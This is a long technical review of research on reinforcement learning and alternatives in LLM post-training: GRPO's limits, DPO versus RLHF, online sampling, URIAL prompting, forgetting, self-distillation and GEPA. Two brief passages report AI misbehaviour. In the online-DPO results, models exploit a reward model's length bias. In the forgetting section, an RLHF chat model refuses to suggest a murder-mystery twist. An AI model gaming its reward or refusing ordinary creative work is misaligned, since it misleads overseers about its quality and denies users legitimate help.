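To find out how rare a success can be before RL misses it, researchers need to know exactly how often the model succeeds without RL. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) made this possible by training small models from scratch on 9 million text games they created.

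In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally opens the chest four times out of five, but in 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works. A failed key gives the same message in both cases, so the player can judge only from the number of failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. When only one more move counts, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

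The models learned from games played by someone who switched with exactly these probabilities, and they copied this closely. After two failures, they chose the hammer 56% of the time. RL with a reward for leaving the room raised this to 77%. After a single failure, when the key is still the better choice, RL lowered the rate of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10%. So RL didn't simply strengthen whatever the model did most.

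The researchers then made early switching rarer in the training games. When the hammer followed two failures in one decision out of 23, most RL runs learned to switch. When the rate was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did, and RL made the hammer even rarer because using the key kept earning rewards. Runs near the boundary usually learned to switch on either all nine kinds of obstacle or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none, 53 on all nine and only 19 on some.

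The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins accounted for which runs succeeded. The researchers could compute this number before training. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning was about 10% with 10 such groups expected, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. If one attempt in 200 succeeds and each group has eight attempts, about 3.9% of groups contain a success, so a run of 1,000 groups would be expected to have about 39 of them and a slightly better than even chance of learning.

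Counting groups rather than attempts also explains why small groups worked better than large ones. Both used 102,400 attempts in total, but 9 in 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 and only 1 in 10 with groups of 256. Further successes in the same group add little to the first, so it helps to spread them across groups.

With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one decision out of 232, as expected from the count. The count implies that a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned. Splitting a run's budget into several separate starts made success less likely, because each restart lost the earlier progress.

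RL differs from repeated sampling in that each reinforced success makes the next one more likely, whereas a frozen model has the same small chance on every try. The gain can also carry over to other problems. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit of changing tools after failures. The tower-puzzle model similarly learned to solve larger puzzles that it could almost never solve before RL.

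For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, then, what RL can learn seems to depend on how likely the base model is to produce a solution and on the training budget. RL can't reinforce a solution that never comes up, but whether one comes up depends on how many groups the run samples, which problems it practises on, and what the model has already learned during training. The threshold of 35 is specific to this small world. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted it to the same 400 runs, and in a further 910 runs with different settings, the count remained the best predictor but the threshold moved. They used models with at most 85 million weights and couldn't yet repeat the test on a language model trained on ordinary text.

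### From small models to open theorems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, trained for hundreds or a few thousand steps on problems with known answers. The leading developers train far larger models with much more RL, so if the limit depends on training compute, it could be very different for their models.

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that had been open for decades. It is very unlikely that anyone could have found those proofs by sampling a base model a few hundred times. But the systems combined large-scale pretraining, RL and extensive search at run time, and the published results don't show how much each contributed. To measure RL's contribution, a developer would have to run the base model with the same search program and the same amount of compute, then see which theorems it could prove.

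## Does preference alignment need reinforcement learning?

A program can check a proof or a sum, but not whether a summary is clear or a refusal is tactful, so developers ask people to judge. RLHF turns those judgements into a reward for RL. Researchers have also tried to get the same result without RL, either by training a model directly on the judgements, as DPO does, or by using only a prompt that shows a base model how an assistant writes.

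### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. Developers first fine-tune a base model on example answers to get the reference model, p₀. They then fit a reward model r to people's choices between pairs of p₀'s answers. Finally, they train the language model with an RL algorithm, usually PPO, on the KL-regularised objective with r as the reward.

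The rule that reward models usually follow to predict people's choices, σ(r(a) − r(b)), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a strength, exp(r), and an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b))

If people chose answer w over answer l, the training loss for that pair is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r is an answer's score. The loss shrinks as w's score increases relative to l's.

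In the school question, the reference model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. If raters compare A with C many times and prefer A, the correct response, 80% of the time, the best-fitting reward model scores A above C by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With β at 0.5, the optimum of the RL phase multiplies the odds of A over C by exp(1.39/0.5), or 16. A therefore goes from half as likely as C to eight times as likely.

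### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-regularised objective, p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Because Z is impractical to compute, Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log( p*(y) / p₀(y) ) + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When we subtract one reward from the other, Z therefore cancels:

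r(w) − r(l) = β log( p*(w) / p₀(w) ) − β log( p*(l) / p₀(l) )

Now put this difference into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training, p, in place of p*:

loss = −log σ( β log( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − β log( p(l) / p₀(l) ) )

This is an ordinary classification loss. The language model learns to predict which answer people chose, and β log(p/p₀) acts as its reward for each answer.

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the model predicts a 50% chance that A beats C. Suppose training then raises A from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers C from 0.6 to 0.5. The implied rewards are 0.5 · log(0.4/0.3) = 0.14 for A and 0.5 · log(0.5/0.6) = −0.09 for C. The predicted chance that A wins is σ(0.23), or 56%. This is still below 80%, so training continues to raise A's probability relative to C's. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*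 (2025) proves more generally that a response gains probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies. The ratio stops changing when A is eight times as likely as C, the same ratio that RLHF reaches.

Researchers disagree about whether to call DPO reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as "RL-free", while *OffSeeker* (2026) calls it "a widely used offline RL method". One reason to call it reinforcement learning is that it has the same target as RLHF, and its implied reward comes from preference data that existed before training rather than being invented afterwards to fit the description. The improvement also depends on the data being right. If someone swapped the labels so that C won 80% of the comparisons, the same loss would make C 32 times as likely as A. But DPO on a fixed dataset lacks the trials in Sutton and Barto's definition, and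 its update isn't the policy gradient.

### Where the equivalence fails

RLHF and DPO share an optimum only under certain assumptions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the closed-form solution comes from optimising over all possible policies, whereas a real network can represent only some of them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the network can represent the best policy, and both optimisations run to completion.

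Even then, the data may not determine the answer. In the example, nobody compared B with anything. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to C's, so it is equally low for a model that gives A 0.80, B 0.10 and C 0.10 and for one that gives A 0.08, B 0.91 and C 0.01. The second model behaves as if people had rated B about 1.8 points above A. A separate reward model's score for B is also a guess. But RLHF then samples B during training, scores it and applies the KL penalty to it, so B's probability can't rise without affecting the training objective. Swamy and colleagues report a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO needs preference data with broader coverage than online methods do, because otherwise it can't keep the policy close to the reference model.

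The same example shows how a preferred answer can lose probability. A fell from 0.3 to 0.08 even though people preferred it, and the loss still improved because C fell even further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, as it does here, since B is also correct, but catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, which can even have the opposite meaning. In real training, *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers, on test data as well as training data. It identifies similarity between the two answers in a pair as an important cause.

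Sparse labels cause another problem. If a dataset contains only one verdict on a pair, the observed win rate is 100%, and the loss keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move. The β in the formula then no longer limits the gap between them.

A model that reaches the shared target may not rank answers as people do. When β is 4, C is still more likely than A at the optimum (the ratio of A to C is 0.71), even though raters preferred A four times out of five. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only under certain conditions and proposes adding explicit constraints to enforce the preference.

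### Fresh samples against fixed pairs

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. Later comparisons have mostly favoured online over offline training. Offline training uses a fixed set of response pairs, while in online training the current model keeps generating new responses for a reward model or an answer check to rank.

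Comparing DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the source of the samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss for online and offline training. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one and so aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They used a separate preference model in place of human judges. On four datasets, online training generally gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also better, even though the search over training settings was wider for the offline runs.

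Neither the coverage of the fixed dataset nor the quality of its answers convincingly explained the gap between online and offline training, and larger models didn't close it. Building the fixed dataset from responses close to what the starting model would write did help, but this resembles the first stage of online training. The offline models were also better at telling which of two answers people preferred, yet they wrote worse answers. Since DPO trains a model to classify answers, this suggests that it can make a model better at classifying answers without making it better at writing them.

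How fresh do the samples have to be? Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often they updated the copy of the model that writes the training responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, an answer check supplied the reward. For general requests, a learned reward model did, and GPT models judged the results on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks:

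| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, all responses from the starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO did about as well as GRPO, though which scored higher depended on the test, and both did much better than offline DPO. On maths, even updating the model that generates the samples only every 100 steps was enough (58.9). So on these tasks, how recent the samples were mattered more than the choice between a preference loss and a policy gradient. The results for general requests call for some caution, because the models learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward long answers. The AlpacaEval score corrects for length, but no people judged the final models.

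The results from 2026 broadly agree. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO, which collects new pairs between rounds, consistently beat offline DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026) compares many algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models using the same software. At 1.5 billion weights, a version of GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, SFT 54.4% and DPO 49.1%, and none of the other 19 DPO variants was significantly better than the original.

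But on the harder MATH benchmark, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of one another, and the GRPO version came fourth. The lead on GSM8K may therefore have come largely from better formatting. Li also tested maths rather than human preferences. The larger models were not trained with online RL, and the ranking of the other methods changed completely on them.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

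Online training outperforms DPO even when its reward model is trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses. This is odd, because training a reward model adds no information about people's preferences. If both methods have the same optimum, online training's extra computation should be wasted.

Swamy and colleagues investigated this with models that summarise posts. They trained the reward model and the DPO policy from the same checkpoint, on the same comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. They used the DPO loss throughout, so only the data differed. The online version did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A round of online training, with no new human judgements, also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

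They then tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that the extra pairs don't help simply by making optimisation easier. Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, so the gap doesn't seem to arise because reward models benefit more than policies from varied comparisons. Both versions used the same regulariser, so a difference in regularisation couldn't explain the gap either.

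They favour an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. For many tasks, the rule for recognising a good answer is simpler than the rule for writing one. In their maze example, we can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one we need to know which way to turn at every square. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn. RLHF first learns the simple rule, as a reward model, and then searches for a policy that scores well under it. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the comparisons, even though its formula looks like that of a reward model. The reward model adds no information, but it limits the search to policies that score well under some simple reward.

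Some evidence supports this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy. If the explanation is correct, the advantage of online training should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. Online training raised the win rate by about one point at most when the model wrote two-word summaries, and brought no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary.

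These two tests are not conclusive. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the human-written summary for a new post, so its scores may be poor, and almost any theory would predict that online training on poor scores fails. Still, the results matched the theory's advance predictions, and the theory could explain why fresh samples help when a learned model has to score them.

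These experiments also narrow down which parts of RL are needed for alignment. Their online method ran DPO on fresh preference pairs and used no policy gradient, but unlike offline DPO, it involved trial and error.

### Alignment by prompt alone

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 examples and got a good assistant. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style. If so, a prompt might be enough to align a model.

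Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. An aligned model, Llama-2-7b-chat, answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the models differed most near the start of an answer.

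These percentages suggest that a good opening and the right style could help the base model a great deal. But as with the borrowed tokens on AIME problems, they don't show that it would have written a similar answer by itself.

Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a fixed prompt, URIAL, of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three sample exchanges. In one exchange, the user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply combines sympathy, a clear refusal and better suggestions. On their own test, in which GPT models rated answers from 1 to 5, the prompt raised the score of the base version of Llama-2-7b from 2.90 to 4.33. Two stronger base models scored higher with the prompt than their official aligned versions did.

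This doesn't show that alignment can work without human feedback. Lin and colleagues modelled the sample answers on ChatGPT's structured style, which they attribute to a reward model trained on human preferences. The prompt therefore reflects some of the human preferences that ChatGPT had already learned through RLHF.

The results also look weaker on another test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran the same prompt on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and included newer models:

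| Model | Lin and colleagues: prompt / tuned | Zhao and colleagues: prompt / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | – | 5.75 / 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The prompt nearly matched tuning only for two of the older models. Much of the shortfall was in the second turn, where the GPT-4 base model's score fell from 7.96 to 5.04, while the tuned GPT-4 stayed at about 9. The prompt contains only single-turn examples, and adding a second turn to them raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Scores rose with more examples but levelled off after 10 to 30.

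Part of URIAL's success also came from its sampling settings. With temperature zero and a repetition penalty, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without any examples, compared with 7.00 with the prompt. But the content of the examples did matter. When Zhao and colleagues paired each question with the answer to a different question, the score dropped to 5.04.

The remaining gap doesn't measure RL's contribution, because the tuned models had also undergone SFT on far more data than fits in a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of good examples for prompting and for SFT, the two methods did about equally well on first turns, but SFT did better on second turns.

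More recent work only partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that base and post-trained models represent text similarly, but that in some models post-training reduced the information available at the position where the model answers. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that training for reasoning may go deeper than training for chat. Lin and colleagues themselves expected that coding, maths and agent tasks would still need tuning.

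### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage a model's older skills, so the score on the new task isn't the only reason to prefer one method to another. In the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues described earlier, RL did less of this damage than SFT. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older skills, so the result doesn't depend on one badly tuned run.

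They also compared the KL divergence with other possible predictors of forgetting in their small image task. The close fit reported earlier was for the KL with the starting model first in the formula. The reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights or the internal activity had moved explained at most 58%.

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could account for the smaller divergence. It trains on the model's own responses, and it pushes down the wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these with four methods on the science task:

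| | No wrong answers used | Wrong answers pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO (a relative of DPO) |
| **The model's own current responses** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

The two methods in the bottom row caused little forgetting, and the two in the top row caused much more. So how much the model forgot depended on whose answers it learned from. The imitation view, which treats REINFORCE as SFT on the model's own correct answers, can explain this as well as the RL view can. In the image task, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model also gave the same trade-off as RL.

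Several papers from 2026 report similar results. *GFT* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that SFT moved furthest from the base model and forgot the most, while GRPO stayed close and kept most of its earlier skills. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the forgetting to tokens in the SFT data that differ from a continuation the model is confident in. A model's own samples contain few such tokens. Leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting, so ordinary SFT can avoid most of it if developers choose the training targets carefully.

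The teacher matters too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on solutions by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more widely than Qwen3-14B-Base, whose own outputs are closer to the teacher's. The Qwen model trained by SFT also beat the RL-trained models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions outside its training.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains the basic effect with a toy model that mixes an old behaviour and a new one. If the SFT data contain only the new behaviour, the best fit gives the old one a weight of zero, even though the model could keep both. If 10% of the data show the old behaviour, its weight settles at 10%. This is consistent with the success of mixing general text into RL in unified training. The toy model's RL-style objective preserves the old behaviour, but partly because its target explicitly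 includes that behaviour.

The KL rule has exceptions. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that an RL-trained model kept more of its earlier skills than an SFT model did, even though it had moved further from the base model in KL. RL also left more of the base model's internal circuit for the old task intact. SFT doesn't always cause forgetting, either. In Li's comparison at 1.5 billion weights, every method, including SFT, stayed within 0.29 points of the untrained model's average on three general tests.

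These experiments mostly trained models on maths, science or tool use, so they are only indirect evidence about training on people's preferences. Lin and colleagues do give two examples from chat models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT, said that Facebook had not changed its corporate name, while the base model with the URIAL prompt gave the new name. Llama-2-70b-chat, trained with RLHF, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

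## Can the effect of a prompt or a reflection be moved into the weights?

The URIAL prompt made base models behave like assistants, but only while its roughly one thousand tokens were in the context. A written reflection also works only while it is in the context. To some extent, developers can convert the product of one method into that of another, for instance by training a model to behave without a prompt as it does with the prompt. They can also, to some extent, use one method in place of another. Both should be possible if prompting, reflection and RL do the same job.

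### A score for each token

The conversion relies on self-distillation, in which one model plays two parts. As the teacher it sees some extra text, as the student it doesn't, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, applied this to feedback on a model's own attempts. Their algorithm, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), repeats four steps:

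1. The model answers a question.
2. The program that checks the answer returns text, such as an error message or a failed test. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the feedback includes that attempt.
3. The model reads the question and the feedback. It doesn't write a new answer, but computes how likely each token of its first answer now is.
4. Training moves the plain model, which sees only the question, towards these revised probabilities.

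If x is the question, y the first answer and f the feedback, the loss adds up a KL divergence for each position t in the answer:

loss = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Training treats the second distribution as fixed, since otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. Now take any candidate z for the next token and define

A(z) = log p(z | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log p(z | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

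Training lowers the loss by following the average of A(z) ∇ log p(z | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) over tokens z drawn from the plain model. This is a policy gradient with A(z) as the advantage. A(z) is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes the token less likely.

Suppose the model answered 556 to the school question, and the feedback is that the school would then have fewer students than its music classes. Without the feedback, the model gave a multiplication sign a probability of 0.6 and a division sign 0.4 after writing "834". With the feedback in view, it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The multiplication sign scores log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and the division sign scores log(0.9/0.4), or +0.81. A token scores zero if its probability is the same with and without the feedback. GRPO instead gives every token of a response the same advantage, and it scores only the tokens that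 the model wrote.

The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives the same result. If the plain model is the reference and the reward for a token is β · A(z), the optimal policy is exactly the teacher's distribution. The feedback determines this reward before the model changes, so the reward isn't invented afterwards.

### SDPO against GRPO

On 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training and testing used the same problems, though the final test added hidden unit tests. The scores therefore don't measure how well either method carries over to new problems.

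Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the teacher saw. The table gives the teacher's accuracy before training, when it wrote new answers itself, and the student's accuracy after 60 steps:

| Feedback in the teacher's context | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the checking program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model, if one existed | 42.4% | 42.6% |
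| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 39.3% | 44.5% |

In three of the four rows, the final student clearly outperformed its first teacher, so SDPO does more than copy one reading of the feedback. The model keeps making new attempts and getting feedback on them. SFT on the first teacher's successful answers reached only 42.7%.

SDPO differs from GRPO in the text it uses and in scoring each token separately. To test whether both differences matter, the researchers averaged A over each response, so that all its tokens got the same score, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO, which suggests that the text and the separate scores both improve performance.

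SDPO can also run when the checker returns only right or wrong, by showing the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. Over five science and tool-use tasks and two models, it averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that lead came from Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and the better of two GRPO versions scored 57.5%. Without that result, the average lead is about one point. GRPO won three of the ten comparisons.

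SDPO depends on how well a model uses its context. Among Qwen3 models, it was only slightly better than GRPO at the smallest size, and its lead was larger in bigger models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO.

The test on single hard questions comes closest to a direct comparison of a prompt with the weights. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn from a question the model has never solved, because a failed attempt still produces an error message. The researchers took nine programming questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 tries, and compared SDPO with independent sampling and with a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, independent sampling in 41.5% and the conversation in 35.6%. On 19 less difficult questions, the figures were 78%, 72.3% and 68.4%.

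The same kind of feedback therefore helped more when it was trained into the weights than when it was kept in the prompt, at least over thousands of attempts. The conversation filled its context window after about 1,000 attempts and had to drop its oldest feedback, which may partly explain why it did worse. The lead over independent sampling also amounts to only about one of the nine questions. Still, the starting teacher's token scores were good enough to lead the student to some solutions, even though that teacher could not solve most of these questions with feedback.

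### Training on written criticism

SDPO's teacher only rescores an old answer. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Yuda Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had the model write a second answer after reading a critique, then trained the plain model on it. (Yuda Song is not the Song behind unified training.) The coefficient in the training update is the second answer's reward minus the average reward of the first answers.

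The choice of average can determine whether the model learns from criticism. Suppose one of four first answers is right and, after criticism, all four second answers are right. If the second answers are compared with their own average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though the criticism corrected every wrong answer. If they are compared with the first answers' average of 0.25, each gets an advantage of 0.75.

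Their other method adds a prediction task to RL over two attempts. The model also learns to predict the text of the critique, given the question and its own answer. The scores below are for first answers, with no critique available at test time. The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO over two attempts | Training on second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
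| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The third and fourth columns show that practice with criticism doesn't reliably improve the first answer by itself. Binary Matrix is a large exception, and the paper's general claim that such practice brings little gain doesn't account for it. Replacing the critiques with a statement of only whether the answer was correct made training on second answers less effective, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic, Qwen3-235B, was nearly 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gain probably came from a stronger model's knowledge, which wasn't available in GRPO training.

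The success of the prediction task is some evidence against the view that RL is the common mechanism, because predicting a critique is ordinary text prediction, even though RL runs alongside it here. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) dropped the task reward altogether. They trained agents to predict what the environment would return after each action, and also to match a teacher that had seen the actual result. With Qwen3-8B, this beat SDPO by 6.4 percentage points and GRPO by 4.1 on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. On AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by writing code, the leads were 10.7 and 3.6 points. SDPO without the prediction task therefore scored lower than GRPO on both benchmarks.

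### When the self-teacher misleads

Correct text in the teacher's context can still produce a bad training signal. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared two kinds of context for Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. One was a complete reference solution, and the other was a critique from a larger model that had seen that solution. The critique copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones.

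Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test set had only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to pick each method's best checkpoint, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

The token scores may explain the difference. Even when the student's answer was entirely correct, the reference solution gave nearly all of its tokens negative scores, because the solution used different wording and a different method. In the school question, a student who divides 834 by two-thirds would lose points at almost every step if the reference solution found one third and tripled it. A critique that called a step correct without copying it also produced negative scores. So A(z) partly measures whether the student's wording appears in the teacher's context.

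Training a model on answers written with a full solution in view can also remove useful habits. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a reasoning model's answers. The model used 182.5 of these words per answer when it worked alone and 8.8 when it had a solution in view, since seeing the solution leaves little uncertainty. They then trained two copies of the model on 800 correct answers each. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% for the copy trained on unaided answers, and to 20.2% for the copy trained on answers written with a solution in view.

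SDPO with full solutions had a similar effect, lowering the same model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test whether losing these words contributed to the drop, Kim and colleagues penalised them during GRPO. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than under SDPO.

Hübotter and colleagues had praised SDPO's short answers, and in their experiments accuracy rose as answers got shorter. The two results may differ because their training questions were less varied. The chemistry set contains six types of question and the programming set reuses its 131 problems, so a model can do well on both by applying a routine confidently. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 maths questions or fewer, SDPO also learned them quickly and gave concise answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training questions.

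A more basic limit is that the student isn't given the reference solution the teacher reads. Suppose half of the reference solutions to the school question find one third first and half divide by two-thirds. The teacher gives the first method a probability of 0.9 after reading the first kind of solution and 0.1 after reading the second. A student that minimises the average divergence, with the teacher's distribution first in the formula, settles at 0.5 and matches neither. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the general result and shows how much the hidden text can matter. Starting from partial answers that had gone wrong, the teacher recovered 77% of the time with the solution and 32% with an unrelated one, while the student recovered 37% of the time.

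*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that students learned less when the teacher was given only the final answer than when it was given a full response. In a task that required arithmetic in base 9, neither teacher nor student wrote the intermediate steps in base 9 more than 4% of the time. But this sensitivity to what the teacher is given may depend on the algorithm. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), which adds a reward-based regulariser, scored between 76.8% and 77.3% on AIME 2024 whether its teacher was given a clean solution, a noisy one or just the answer.

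### Replacing training with a better prompt

Instead of moving a prompt into the weights, a developer can leave the weights alone and put the effort into the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this. GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto, and a rollout here is one scored run of the system on one example:

1. Run the system with a current prompt on a few training examples, and record its reasoning, tool calls, scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors.
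2. Have a language model read the record, work out which instructions led to the failures, and rewrite the prompt.
3. Discard the new prompt unless it scores better on the same examples. If it does, score it on a separate selection set.
4. Pick the next prompt to rewrite from those that score best on at least one example in the selection set, and repeat.

The last step keeps specialised prompts in the search. Suppose one prompt solves examples 1, 2 and 3, and another solves only example 4. A search that always rewrote the prompt with the best average would drop the second one. GEPA picks it a quarter of the time, so later rewrites can build on what it does well. Over four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, about twice the gain from always rewriting the best prompt.

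The February 2026 version of the paper compares GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, again with Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
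| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark in the table except AIME 2025. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But GRPO was not a strong baseline on IFBench, where it ended up below the untrained model, or on HotpotQA, where it gained only one point. GEPA also used written feedback that GRPO never received. The two methods therefore differed in the information they learned from, as well as in whether they stored what they learned in the prompt or the weights.

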